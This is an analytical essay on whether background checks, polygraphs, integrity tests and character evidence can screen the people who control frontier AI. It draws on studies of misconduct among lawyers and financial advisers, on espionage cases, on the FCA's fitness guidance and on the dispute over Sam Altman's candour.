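| Psychological diagnosis or treatment | 4.1% | 1.9% | +2.2 points, weakly significant, for minor discipline only |
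| Law school in the bottom half of the rankings | 59% | 36.8% | +1.7 points |

Several of these items roughly double the risk, but only from 2.4 per cent to about 5 per cent, and no bar examiner would turn down an applicant with a 95 per cent chance of an unblemished career. Being male, which nobody proposes as a ground for rejection, added 2.5 percentage points, almost as much as bad credit.

Levin and colleagues also combined all the information in the files in a single model and treated a probability above 50 per cent as a prediction of discipline. The model identified two of the 145 disciplined lawyers with usable files. It cleared all 1,198 lawyers who were never disciplined, but so would a model that cleared every applicant. The 50 per cent threshold is demanding, and a lower one would have identified more of the disciplined lawyers but also flagged more of the others.

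Character may not explain even the links the researchers found. Lawyers who work alone or in small firms make up less than half of the profession but receive over 90 per cent of all discipline. These lawyers often have distressed clients and have less office support, so letters go unanswered. An applicant from a poorer family is more likely to have debts, attend a lower-ranked law school and end up in a small practice. The debts would then predict discipline without causing it or being evidence about honesty.

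The files also left things out. None recorded any academic misconduct, which is hard to believe of more than a thousand law graduates, and only about 1 per cent of applicants reported addiction or treatment for it. The Connecticut result therefore applies only to what applicants disclosed and examiners could check. An earlier study of 52 disciplined lawyers in Minnesota found that applicants with troubled histories were four times as likely to commit misconduct, but one of its authors later said it was not conducted scientifically.

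Past conduct has predicted later misconduct somewhat better in other professions, according to research that Levin reviews. Among 235 doctors whom state boards had disciplined, the strongest warning sign in their medical school files was unprofessional behaviour that supervisors had described at the time. In a study of junior doctors, those with low ratings for professionalism were nearly twice as likely to be disciplined later, but most of them never were.

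Researchers found that discrepancies and omissions in what police recruits told the force about their past helped distinguish officers who later faced discipline from those who did not. Officials who grant security clearances already treat a false answer on the form as worse than most of what it conceals, and this finding is the best support for that practice.

### People the studies cannot see

These studies all count misconduct that someone detected or alleged, so they can show a link between past and later misconduct where none exists. Suppose 40 of 1,000 advisers with a record cheat a customer, and so do 40 of 1,000 advisers without one. If regulators watch the first group more closely and catch half its cheats, but catch only a quarter of those in the second, the data will show 20 offenders against 10. Advisers with a record will appear twice as likely to cheat, even though both groups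 cheat at the same rate.

Undetected misconduct can also hide a real link, because some people with clean records have offended without being caught, which makes the comparison group look more like the known offenders. Egan and colleagues found that past offences remained highly predictive when they counted only the clearest cases of dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised trading. That makes it less likely that trivial complaints drive the result, but it does not remove the problem of detection. A fivefold difference is also harder to explain by closer monitoring of known offenders than a twofold one.

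Studying only people who were admitted also distorts the results. Nobody knows how the applicants whom Connecticut's bar examiners rejected or deterred would have behaved as lawyers. If examiners rejected the applicants with the most alarming histories and admitted only those who seemed to have reformed, the remaining histories would predict little, partly because the screening had worked. The bar excludes very few applicants, so this can explain only a small part of the weak result. It matters more for advisers with criminal records, whom FINRA screens more heavily.

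Researchers also lose track of people who leave. About 27 per cent of advisers with a new offence drop out of the data by the following year, compared with 9 per cent of all advisers, and some of them move to work that FINRA doesn't supervise. In *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025) studied what happened when FINRA pressed firms to part with risky brokers. Thousands left FINRA's supervision, which would have improved its own figures, but most of them stayed in financial services as insurance agents, where they arguably faced less monitoring.

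### What carries over to AI leaders

No study of this kind covers the people who control frontier AI, and there are too few of them to study this way. If the leading companies had 200 such people in total, and they resembled financial advisers, about 14 would have misconduct on their record. Over ten years, those 14 would be expected to commit about four offences and the other 186 about eight. If chance shifted two offences from one group to the other, the risk associated with a record could appear twice or half as large. The true rate among AI leaders might be ten times higher or lower than among advisers, and ten years of data would give only a rough idea of which.

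Advisers' conduct is also much better documented. Their customers can complain through a formal channel, their firms must report the complaint, and FINRA sorts and publishes it. The heads of AI companies attract plenty of accusations in lawsuits, memoirs and the press, but hardly any formal findings. The class actions and restatements that Griffin and colleagues counted occur mainly at listed companies, so a privately held AI company would rarely have either.

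Egan and colleagues found that even unproved complaints against financial advisers, which customers had withdrawn or firms had denied, predicted later misconduct to some extent. But those complaints came from customers with money at stake and concerned a standard list of wrongs. An accusation against a well-known founder may come from a competitor, a co-founder who lost a power struggle or somebody who has read other accusations, so it might predict less, though it isn't possible to tell from the adviser data how much less.

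The misconduct also differs between advisers and AI leaders. A typical adviser's offence is selling an unsuitable investment, with a median settlement of $40,000, and the adviser has the chance to repeat it every week. The offence feared from an AI leader might be a single lie about a safety test, under pressure that the person has never faced before. Both a record of small frauds and a spotless career may be poor guides to behaviour in that situation. The law professor Deborah Rhode made a similar objection to the bar's inquiry almost thirty years before the Connecticut study, writing that it comes too early, before applicants have felt the pressures of practice. Founders at least have years of relevant behaviour behind them by the time a regulator could assess them.

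Past misconduct is probably more informative the more closely it resembles the conduct a regulator is worried about. In finance, past misconduct in the same job was a much stronger predictor than an earlier criminal record. Among repeat offenders, advisers who had committed a particular type of offence were 8 to 19 percentage points more likely to commit that type again. About a third of the disputes involved misrepresenting or omitting key facts, the type of adviser misconduct closest to deceiving a board or a regulator about an AI model. So a documented case of a chief executive misleading directors about test results should count for more than a drink-driving conviction, a bankruptcy or an affair, even though these are much easier to find.

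## Why rare misconduct is hard to screen for

Financial advisers with a misconduct record are much more likely than their colleagues to commit misconduct, yet most of them don't in any given year. The rarer the misconduct, the more innocent people a screening test flags for each guilty one. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the evidence on the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. Its report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), used spies to illustrate the problem of false alarms.

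In one example, 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies. Examiners can fail anyone who shows even weak signs of deception, which catches most of the spies, or fail only those who show strong signs, which spares most of the loyal employees.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
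| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the second setting, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

The example overstates the polygraph's accuracy. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory data. Most of the experiments behind such figures concerned a specific incident, typically a mock crime. An examiner who screens employees has no incident to ask about and must ask general questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Two people who committed the same small breach may understand that question differently. Anxiety about the test can also produce the same responses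 as lying, and a spy may learn to control those responses.

The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. Congress told the Department of Energy to consider the report when revising its polygraph programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

### How many flagged people are guilty

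The same arithmetic applies to any screening method, including an interview or a background investigation. It needs three numbers: the base rate *b*, the share *s* of guilty people whom the test catches, and the share *f* of innocent people whom it wrongly flags. Out of everyone tested, a fraction *bs* is guilty and flagged, and a fraction (1 − *b*)*f* is innocent and flagged. The share of flagged people who are guilty is therefore

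*bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When the polygraph is set to catch most spies, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, which gives the 0.5 per cent in the table.

Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for frontier AI, so the ones that follow are invented. Suppose there are 40 controllers, 2 of whom would seriously abuse their power, and a test that catches 80 per cent of such people and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. On average it flags 1.6 of the 2 and 3.8 of the other 38. That makes 5.4 people, about 30 per cent of whom are guilty. ("Guilty" is shorthand, since the abuse lies in the future.)

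This result is about 60 times the polygraph's 0.5 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that one controller in 20 is dangerous, rather than one employee in 1,000. The next table changes only that assumption.

| Would-be abusers among the 40 | Guilty and flagged | Innocent and flagged | Share of flagged who are guilty | Chance that someone who passes is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
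| 1 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 17% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 67% | 5.3% |

Someone who believes that great power attracts unscrupulous people would start near the bottom of the table, while someone who thinks AI leaders are much like other executives might start at the top, or above it. They would interpret the same test result very differently, and neither could prove the other wrong.

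With so few people, the results could also differ a lot from the averages by chance. In the case with two would-be abusers, the test has a 36 per cent chance of passing at least one of them and a 98 per cent chance of flagging at least one innocent controller.

The small numbers make it easier for a regulator to follow up on a failed test. Doctors who screen for a disease often have a more accurate second test for patients who test positive. The council said the polygraph has no such follow-up, and advised agencies to use a failed test only as a trigger for a detailed investigation, if they use it at all. Investigating 1,606 employees to find eight spies would be a huge undertaking, but a regulator could easily investigate five or six controllers.

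If that investigation were as accurate as the first test and independent of it, about 77 per cent of the people who failed both would be guilty. More abusers would escape, however, because only 1.3 of the 2 would fail both. It is also doubtful that the two would be independent. If the first inquiry flagged a founder because of a hostile former colleague, and the second interviews the same colleague, the second adds much less evidence than an independent inquiry would.

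### When a small risk is too large

A 30 per cent chance of guilt would not convict anybody of theft, but it seems an alarming risk to accept in someone who can release a dangerous AI model. Decision theory can make this objection exact. Let *p* be the chance that a particular person would commit serious misconduct, *C* the cost of wrongly excluding someone, and *L* the loss from wrongly admitting someone. Admitting the person has an expected cost of *pL*, and excluding them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Exclusion pays when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

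*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

If a wrongful admission is nine times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, the regulator should exclude anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 10 per cent. Criminal courts weigh the two errors the opposite way. They demand near certainty because they treat a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal.

In the invented case with two would-be abusers, a controller who fails the test has a 30 per cent chance of being one of them, so the regulator should exclude that person if *L* is more than about 2.4 times *C*. A controller who passes still has a 1.2 per cent chance, so the regulator should exclude that person too if *L* is more than about 86 times *C*. The test result affects the decision only between these two thresholds, because the regulator should accept every controller below the lower one and exclude every controller above the higher one.

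If a controller's misconduct could kill thousands of people, *L* is probably far above the upper value. The rule would then exclude all 40 controllers and nearly anyone else the companies proposed, because no realistic inquiry could show that a person's risk is below 0.1 or 0.01 per cent.

This reasoning leaves out whoever takes over. If the successor would commit serious misconduct with probability *q*, exclusion is worthwhile only when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C* + *qL*. Replacing one controller who passed the test with another who passed it gains nothing, however large *L* is. Replacing a flagged controller with one who passed reduces the risk by about 28 percentage points. High stakes are a good reason to prefer the less risky of two available people, but they don't show that nobody is fit for the job.

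*C* is also easy to underestimate. It includes the harm to the excluded person and the loss of a leader who may have been unusually careful. If the company's customers and engineers then move to a more reckless competitor, the exclusion could contribute to the disaster the regulator feared. And because nobody can measure *L*, an official who wants to exclude a particular founder can justify it by assuming a large enough catastrophe.

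If a 1.2 per cent risk is intolerable, vetting alone cannot solve the problem, and the company also has to reduce how much harm one person can do. Suppose two controllers who have both passed vetting must agree before anyone can move the model weights. If their characters are unrelated, the chance that both are would-be abusers is about 1 in 7,500. That figure is optimistic for co-founders who chose each other, but even a much weaker version of this safeguard would reduce the risk more than any plausible improvement in the test.

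### Questionnaires that measure integrity

Employers have tried for decades to measure integrity directly, mostly with questionnaires for job applicants. Overt integrity tests include questions about attitudes to theft and sometimes about past dishonesty. Personality-based tests assess traits such as dependability, with their purpose disguised.

In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined 665 results from earlier research. They published the work in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. Across all the studies of misconduct at work, such as theft, absence and rule-breaking, they estimated a correlation of 0.47 between test scores and behaviour, on a scale where 0 means the scores predict nothing and 1 means they predict perfectly.

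The average is misleading because many studies asked people to report their own misconduct, often at the same time as they took the test. The studies most useful for hiring tested applicants and later checked their conduct against outside evidence, such as company records. In those studies, the correlation was 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the correlation for overt tests was only 0.13.

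*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) used stricter criteria for including studies. It estimated that test scores had a correlation of 0.42 with misconduct that people reported themselves, 0.15 with employee records and 0.11 with reports by others. Studies by the tests' publishers also found a higher correlation with job performance (0.27) than other studies did (0.12).

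The two teams then argued about the difference. Ones and colleagues objected in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that their critics had used only part of the available data. The critics answered in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 per cent of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Sackett and Schmitt tried to settle the matter in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (2012) but could not, because neither team had documented all of its estimates in enough detail.

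Even the higher correlation, 0.39, would be of limited use for choosing controllers. Suppose test scores and misconduct both follow a bell curve, and a regulator flags the people with the four worst scores out of 40. On average, those four would include 0.6 of the two worst offenders if the correlation were 0.39, and 0.3 if it were 0.15. Four people picked at random would include 0.2. The invented test in the earlier example, which found 1.6 of the two, was much better than anything these studies support.

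These tests might work better on executives than on shop assistants. Ones and colleagues expected them to predict misconduct less well in complex jobs, where people might be better at faking answers or hiding what they had done, but found a correlation of 0.68 in the most complex jobs. That figure comes from only 21 studies, covering 2,246 people, and does not separate people's own admissions from outside evidence. It also concerns ordinary misconduct at work, which is very different from misleading a regulator about a dangerous model. A chief executive who risked losing a company could also hire a coach to prepare for the questionnaire.

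### Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in leaders

Some people worry more about a leader with a dangerous personality than about ordinary dishonesty. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that such a leader could do lasting harm to humanity if they controlled advanced technology. They focus on narcissism (inflated self-importance and a craving for admiration), psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt), Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends) and sadism. They suspect that people with these traits are overrepresented among business leaders, because the traits often come with a strong desire for power and may help people get it.

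Psychologists mostly measure traits such as psychopathy with questionnaires and interviews, and a clever manipulator can fake the answers. Much of the research also relies on people diagnosed by doctors. These people have often committed a crime or sought help with severe problems, so they probably differ from those who reach the top of a company. A standard checklist for psychopathy, for instance, scores impulsiveness and poor planning as well as cruelty and manipulativeness. Althaus and Baumann think someone who is cruel but not impulsive is probably more dangerous than someone who is both. That person is also less likely to have an arrest record or unpaid debts, and could easily pass a conventional background check.

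Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop "manipulation-proof" measures of these traits. One option is to ask colleagues and former associates, though a manipulator may have charmed, bribed or frightened them. Brain scans might be harder to fool, for example if they could show that someone feels pleasure at another's pain. But that would need much more scientific progress, and a scan developed by studying convicted psychopaths might miss successful ones. Behavioral tests that hide which trait they measure seem to have low validity so far.

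Althaus and Baumann believe that, besides informing a regulator, a trusted test for psychopathy could turn private suspicion of a leader into common knowledge if the result were public. Without objective evidence, supporters can dismiss such suspicion as slander, and anyone who voices it risks reprisals, even if many people share it. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that a government could also use such a test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

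Even a perfect test of narcissism would predict future misconduct imperfectly, because most narcissists presumably never do anything catastrophic. Althaus and Baumann say the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as war and extremism, is fairly weak. They also note that historians may find dark traits more readily in leaders who caused great harm.

Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, applies the argument to AI companies in *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023). In an ordinary technology company, he writes, a narcissistic or manipulative chief executive may attract investors and outwit competitors, and shareholders bear much of the loss if the executive's bets fail. He thinks AI is more like a weapon of mass destruction, and the American military screens the people who control such weapons. He wants wiser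 people to oversee decisions about AI, and would bar leaders who turn out to be making "dark decisions" from the industry.

The comparison is reasonable in terms of the stakes, but a workable test is harder to design. Watkins offers an illustrative questionnaire, which he says is not a real instrument. It counts "I am a risk-taker" against a person, which would apply to almost any company founder. It also penalizes worrying a lot about making mistakes, which many people would welcome in somebody about to release a powerful AI model.

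### What was known about Ames, Hanssen and Ivins

Personality tests are meant to detect dangers that nobody has noticed. But in three of the best-known failures of American vetting, colleagues or officials already had important evidence and did little with it.

FBI agents arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, in February 1994, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). He had been selling secrets to Moscow for almost nine years. At least ten intelligence sources died as a result, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*. He was frequently drunk during those years, according to Ott's *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (1994). People at the CIA knew about his sudden, unexplained wealth and often mentioned him as a suspect, the Deseret News reported in *CIA Chief Called Too Lenient in Ames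 Case* (1994).

Drinking and unexplained wealth are warning signs in the clearance guidelines. The Senate committee blamed a bureaucracy that was "excessively tolerant of serious personal and professional misconduct", according to The Moscow Times' *Ames Case*. The CIA reprimanded 11 officials over the Ames case, six of whom had already retired, but did not dismiss or demote any of them.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, showed almost none of the usual warning signs. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes him as a married father of six who went to Mass every day, spent modestly and had no trouble with alcohol, drugs or gambling. The FBI's checks before it hired him gave no hint of what he would do. In 25 years it reinvestigated him once and never gave him a polygraph test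 or asked him for a financial disclosure form.

The best evidence against Hanssen was how he handled secrets. He disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was supposed to be questioning. Colleagues tried informally to limit what he saw, and somebody told a supervisor, who took no formal action. He broke into his colleagues' computers, then reported it as if he were exposing a security flaw. Years later, FBI technicians caught him trying to install password-breaking software, and he said he needed it to connect a colour printer. None of this went into his security file. He also searched the FBI's case system for his own name to see whether he was under investigation. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed those records only after someone alleged wrongdoing. Meanwhile, the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA employee for Hanssen's espionage.

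The case of Bruce Ivins needs more caution, because no court tested the evidence against him. Ivins researched anthrax at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. In 2001, posted letters containing anthrax killed five people and made at least 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Ivins alone sent them. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him. Some of his colleagues maintain that he was innocent. CBS News' *Panel* (2011) reported that a scientific review found the link between the letters and his flask of spores was not "definitive".

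The vetting failed whether or not he was guilty. A panel of mostly psychiatrists found that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from the clearance he needed when the laboratory hired him in 1980. He left that history off his annual medical forms, but on other forms he named a psychiatrist who had treated him, and he signed several waivers of medical privacy. Investigators never interviewed her or read her records, according to CBS News. In his final months at the laboratory, colleagues saw his condition deteriorate but did not report it.

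The panel's judgement has weaknesses. Its chairman was a longtime FBI consultant, and its members studied Ivins's records after the FBI had named him as the killer. They did not claim that a psychiatrist could have predicted he would become an attacker. None of them believes that a profile of a bioterrorist exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

The same investigation shows how a false positive can harm someone. The FBI concentrated for months on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who once had access to the same strain of anthrax and had prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats the disease. He was taking the drug for an infection. Genetic analysis later led investigators to rule him out, and he received a $4.6 million settlement after suing over leaks about him, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011).

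All of these warning signs look clearer in hindsight. Nobody has counted the loyal CIA officers who drank too much, the careless FBI agents who never sold a secret, or the scientists with a psychiatric history who harmed no one. The three cases therefore provide almost no information about how many innocent people the same signs would have flagged.

An inquiry takes a few days of an investigator's time, while an exclusion can end a person's career, so a very small chance of guilt is enough to justify asking where Ames got his money or why Hanssen needed to break passwords. At an AI company, an inquiry might be justified if a chief executive twice overrides a restriction on moving model weights and gives an implausible reason. Hanssen's subordinates noticed his carelessness but didn't tell his superiors. A chief executive's only superior is the board, so subordinates would need someone outside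 the company who could receive their report and investigate it.

### People who never apply

Accuracy figures count only the people who take a test. Vetting may also stop people from applying, or from misbehaving once in the job. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably has some deterrent value and also leads people to admit things they would otherwise hide, but it had only anecdotes and indirect evidence for this.

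Such benefits can make a test look worse. Suppose that vetting deters one of the two would-be abusers among the 40 controllers, and an honest person takes the job. The industry is now safer, and the expected number of abusers who pass falls from 0.4 to 0.2. But the share of flagged people who are guilty also falls, from 30 per cent to 17 per cent, so a critic could object that a larger share of the regulator's flags are false alarms.

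Self-selection would probably work better on newcomers than on the founders now in charge. A candidate for a British banking post can quietly withdraw, as many did when the regulator became stricter, and lose only that job. An AI founder would have to give up a company, and might instead resign as chief executive but keep control through shares. A prospective investor, or a manager hoping to succeed the founder, could more easily decide that the scrutiny was not worth it.

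Screening may also deter honest people. The council warned that polygraph screening could drive people with scarce skills out of government work. A careful engineer with a history of depression may dread an investigation more than a confident liar does. Officials can also relax other precautions because they have become complacent about the people who pass. The council considered this a danger to national security.

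Deterrence depends on what people believe, even if they are wrong. The council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than a fake one that the person believes is real, and it expected the effect to fade as people learned that the test was unreliable. A signed statement about safety testing should deter lies for longer, because investigators can compare it with the company's own logs, and a chief executive who knows how that check works still has reason to fear it.

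## How to weigh ambiguous evidence of character

Investigators looking into a controller's past may well find an old colleague's untested complaint, conflicting accounts of a meeting, a string of small lapses, a disreputable friend and a competitor's lawsuit. An honest person who has run a large company for ten years could easily have some of each. All of these are adverse information, meaning anything on a person's record or reported about them that counts against trusting them. Investigators will seldom find clearer adverse information, such as a conviction or a forged document.

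### Private conduct and unproven allegations

Britain's conduct regulator, the FCA, has set out how banks and other financial firms should treat such material. Its policy statement *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services* (PS25/23, 2025) introduces guidance on behaviour such as bullying, harassment and violence, and on what a person does outside work. The guidance took effect on 1 September 2026. Of the 79 responses to the draft, 77 agreed that firms needed it.

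Private conduct counts mainly if it shows a "material risk" that the person will break the regulator's standards. Under the legal text that the FCA (2025) published with its policy statement, a remote or speculative risk is not enough. Firms should also not assume that people will repeat at work what they do at home. Dishonesty, however, is always relevant, even in private life. Under these rules, an AI founder's bitter divorce would mean little, but lying to the divorce court about assets would matter.

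Some private conduct can count even when the person is unlikely to repeat it at work. It may show a willingness to disregard ethical or legal obligations, abuse a position of trust or exploit vulnerable people. It may also be so serious that letting the person work in finance could undermine public confidence. A prison sentence, even a suspended one, will probably meet that test. Seven respondents feared that the phrase "ethical obligations" would lead firms to judge employees' politics. The FCA replied that a firm should rely on objective evidence of repeated misconduct, not on its view of an employee's beliefs or morality.

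Firms need not monitor their employees' private lives unless they have a good reason to look, such as an allegation that would call the person's fitness into question if true. They do not have to investigate allegations that are trivial, that they reasonably consider implausible, or that would not matter even if true. The FCA accepts that firms will often rely on criminal convictions and the findings of courts, regulators and public inquiries, because they have limited means of investigating, say, an alleged assault at somebody's home. They should still consider what they can reasonably do and, where appropriate, ask the person for an explanation. The FCA does not promise to limit its own assessments in the same way.

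In the draft, the FCA had also told firms that failing to establish whether an allegation was true did not excuse them from reporting it. Sixteen respondents objected, most of them concerned about unfairness and lawsuits, and the FCA deleted the sentence. It kept the underlying rule that firms must report, within seven business days, any information that would reasonably be material to a senior manager's fitness, which can include an ongoing criminal investigation. The FCA says it treats unproven allegations with "all due caution" and updates its records when it learns the outcome. The regulator can therefore keep an allegation on file without treating it as true, and compare it with a second one years later.

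The guidance is less definite about small lapses. Repeated minor breaches of the law may raise doubts about whether someone will follow the regulator's rules, but firms have to judge for themselves how many breaches are too many. The draft gave frequent minor driving offences as an example. The FCA dropped it after respondents complained that it set too high a standard for private life and would force firms to look for speeding fines.

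Under the FCA's guidance, people can lawfully express controversial views on social media without calling their fitness into question, even if the views upset their colleagues. The FCA removed the word "offensive" from this passage to avoid implying that offensive posts could never matter. Threats of violence would count, as would posts that showed a material risk of harassment at work. An AI regulator would need a similar rule. A founder who argues that governments should leave AI alone has expressed a political opinion, and a regulator that held it against him would soon be choosing leaders by their politics. The regulator could still count it against him if he told staff to ignore a reporting duty.

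Most of these limits protect private life, but an accusation that a chief executive misled the board concerns work. The FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation* lists dismissals, formal findings, settlements in civil lawsuits, investigations by other authorities and even private criticism by a regulator. If someone resigned after being asked to, the reason for the request matters.

The guidance also assumes that a firm is willing to investigate its own senior people. A board whose members owe their seats to a founder could "reasonably" find almost any allegation against the founder implausible, so an AI regulator could not let the company decide whether an allegation is plausible.

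### Doubt and proof

The FCA's guidance helps firms decide which allegations to examine but sets no figure for how sure they must be. Other systems have clearer but conflicting rules. American security clearance officials resolve doubts against the applicant. Civil courts in Britain and the United States generally ask whether something is more likely than not to have happened, the standard the tribunal applied to Jes Staley, the former Barclays chief executive. Under that standard, a court treats an event as fact if the judge thinks it 51 per cent likely, but as if it never happened if the judge thinks it 49 per cent likely.

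The two rules can produce opposite results from the same evidence. Suppose a founder faces three unrelated allegations of lying to investors, and each is 40 per cent likely to be true. A civil court would find none of them proved. But the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent, so a clearance adjudicator would still have reason for doubt.

The civil standard suits a decision that takes away someone's livelihood, because the person can answer a specific charge and settle the matter. But a careful liar, who leaves some evidence of many deceptions and conclusive evidence of none, will keep winning under it. The doubt rule catches that person but also makes accusations powerful. If doubt alone were enough to remove the head of an AI company, a competitor could create it just by filing a lawsuit.

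Officials can resolve part of the conflict by separating past events from predictions. The civil standard works well for past events, such as whether a founder told the directors on a certain day that a test was complete. Nobody can prove in the same sense that she will deceive a regulator next year, because that is a prediction. A regulator could require proof of the events and still refuse approval because the proved events left it unsure about the person.

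### How much a second accusation adds

Several accusations together can justify more confidence than any one of them alone, but only if they come from separate sources.

A regulator starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a founder habitually deceives his directors. A former colleague then accuses him of it. Assume that such an accusation is three times as likely if he is dishonest as if he is honest, since honest people attract accusations too. The odds of dishonesty begin at 1 to 9. The accusation multiplies them by three, to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25 per cent. Each further independent accusation multiplies them by three again, so that after *n* of them

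odds of dishonesty = (1 ÷ 9) × 3ⁿ.

| Accusations | Odds of dishonesty | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two, independent | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three, independent | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Four, independent | 81 to 9 | 90% |
| Eight, independent | 6,561 to 9 | 99.9% |
| Eight, all repeating one source | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Eight, overlapping: each after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.2 | 10.7 to 9 | 54% |

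Eight people who repeat what one colleague told them add no evidence to hers, because they would repeat it whether or not she was right. The regulator's estimate stays at 25 per cent. Real accusers are usually only partly independent. They worked at the same company, compared notes and read the same articles, but some also saw things for themselves.

The regulator should also count the people who did not accuse him. Suppose 6 per cent of the people who work closely with a dishonest founder accuse him of deceit, and 2 per cent of those who work with an honest one do, which is the same threefold ratio. If 8 of his 100 close colleagues have accused him, all independently, the probability that he is dishonest is 94 per cent. If it is 8 out of 200, the probability is only 20 per cent, because each of the 192 others counts slightly in his favour. A lawyer or journalist who presents eight accusers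 without saying how many people they approached has left out a number that matters a great deal. (Silence is weaker evidence if the colleagues hold shares in the company or have signed agreements not to criticise it.)

Some accusations should multiply the odds of dishonesty by less than three, and others by more. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a founder is dishonest. If a competitor would accuse a dishonest founder 90 per cent of the time and an honest one 60 per cent of the time, the competitor's accusation multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises that chance to 14 per cent. Someone who stands to lose a job by speaking might be ten times as likely to speak if the accusation is true, which would raise the chance from 10 per cent to 53 per cent. Nobody can measure these ratios for real people, but an official who has to write down a rough figure for each accuser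 will at least notice when the same source appears twice.

### Sources, documents and motives

Investigators should trace each accusation back to whoever saw or heard the event, and count only those witnesses. They should list each event once, even if a complaint mentions it under "lying", "manipulation" and "poor governance".

Investigators should then look for documents made at the time, such as test logs, which are not distorted by grudges or fading memory. They need the whole exchange when they read messages, because selected screenshots can make an ordinary argument look sinister. Documents are especially useful when two witnesses contradict each other. Both may be sincere. For example, a chief executive who says "legal is fine with this" may mean that one lawyer raised no objection, while the listener hears that the department has approved it. The lawyer's own messages could show which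 was closer to the truth.

Investigators should also ask whether accusers and defenders stand to gain from what they say. Such a motive makes a statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false. Rivals and dismissed colleagues are sometimes the only people who both know what happened and are free to talk about it.

A count of small lapses means little unless investigators know how many chances the person had to commit them. Five wrong statements are alarming out of ten but ordinary out of a thousand. Checking whom the errors favoured also helps. If honest mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt the person who makes them, the chance that eight would all help is 1 in 256.

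Association with wrongdoers is weak evidence of bad character without evidence of what the person knew and did. The American security clearance guidelines count association with people involved in crime against an applicant, but make allowances if the applicant was unaware of the crime or the association has ended. Staley was banned for a misleading letter about a friendship, not for the friendship itself.

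### The dispute over Sam Altman's candour

The best-documented dispute about the honesty of a frontier AI leader concerns Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Altman denies being dishonest, and the federal court that heard the accusations in 2026 did not decide whether they were true.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The directors said that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" and that this had hindered the board in its responsibilities, according to Value The Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Nearly all of the company's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for his return and the board's resignation, Good Morning America reported, and he was chief executive again four days after his dismissal. The letter is poor evidence about his candour with the directors, since few of the signatories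 could have known what he had told them, and many had a financial stake in the company's survival.

OpenAI (2023) announced that two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

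According to OpenAI's summary of the review, WilmerHale found that trust had broken down between the old board and Altman. It concluded that the board's announcement had accurately given the directors' reasons for removing Altman, and that those reasons did not concern product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman address their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal." The new board declared its full confidence in him.

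Both sides can cite this summary, but it does not settle whether Altman was candid. The directors sincerely gave lack of candour as their reason, but they could still have been wrong. Conduct that does not mandate removal could be blameless, or bad enough to justify removal without requiring it. The published findings do not address whether any particular statement by Altman was false. The company had already reinstated him when it commissioned the review, although Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to remove him, later testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence.

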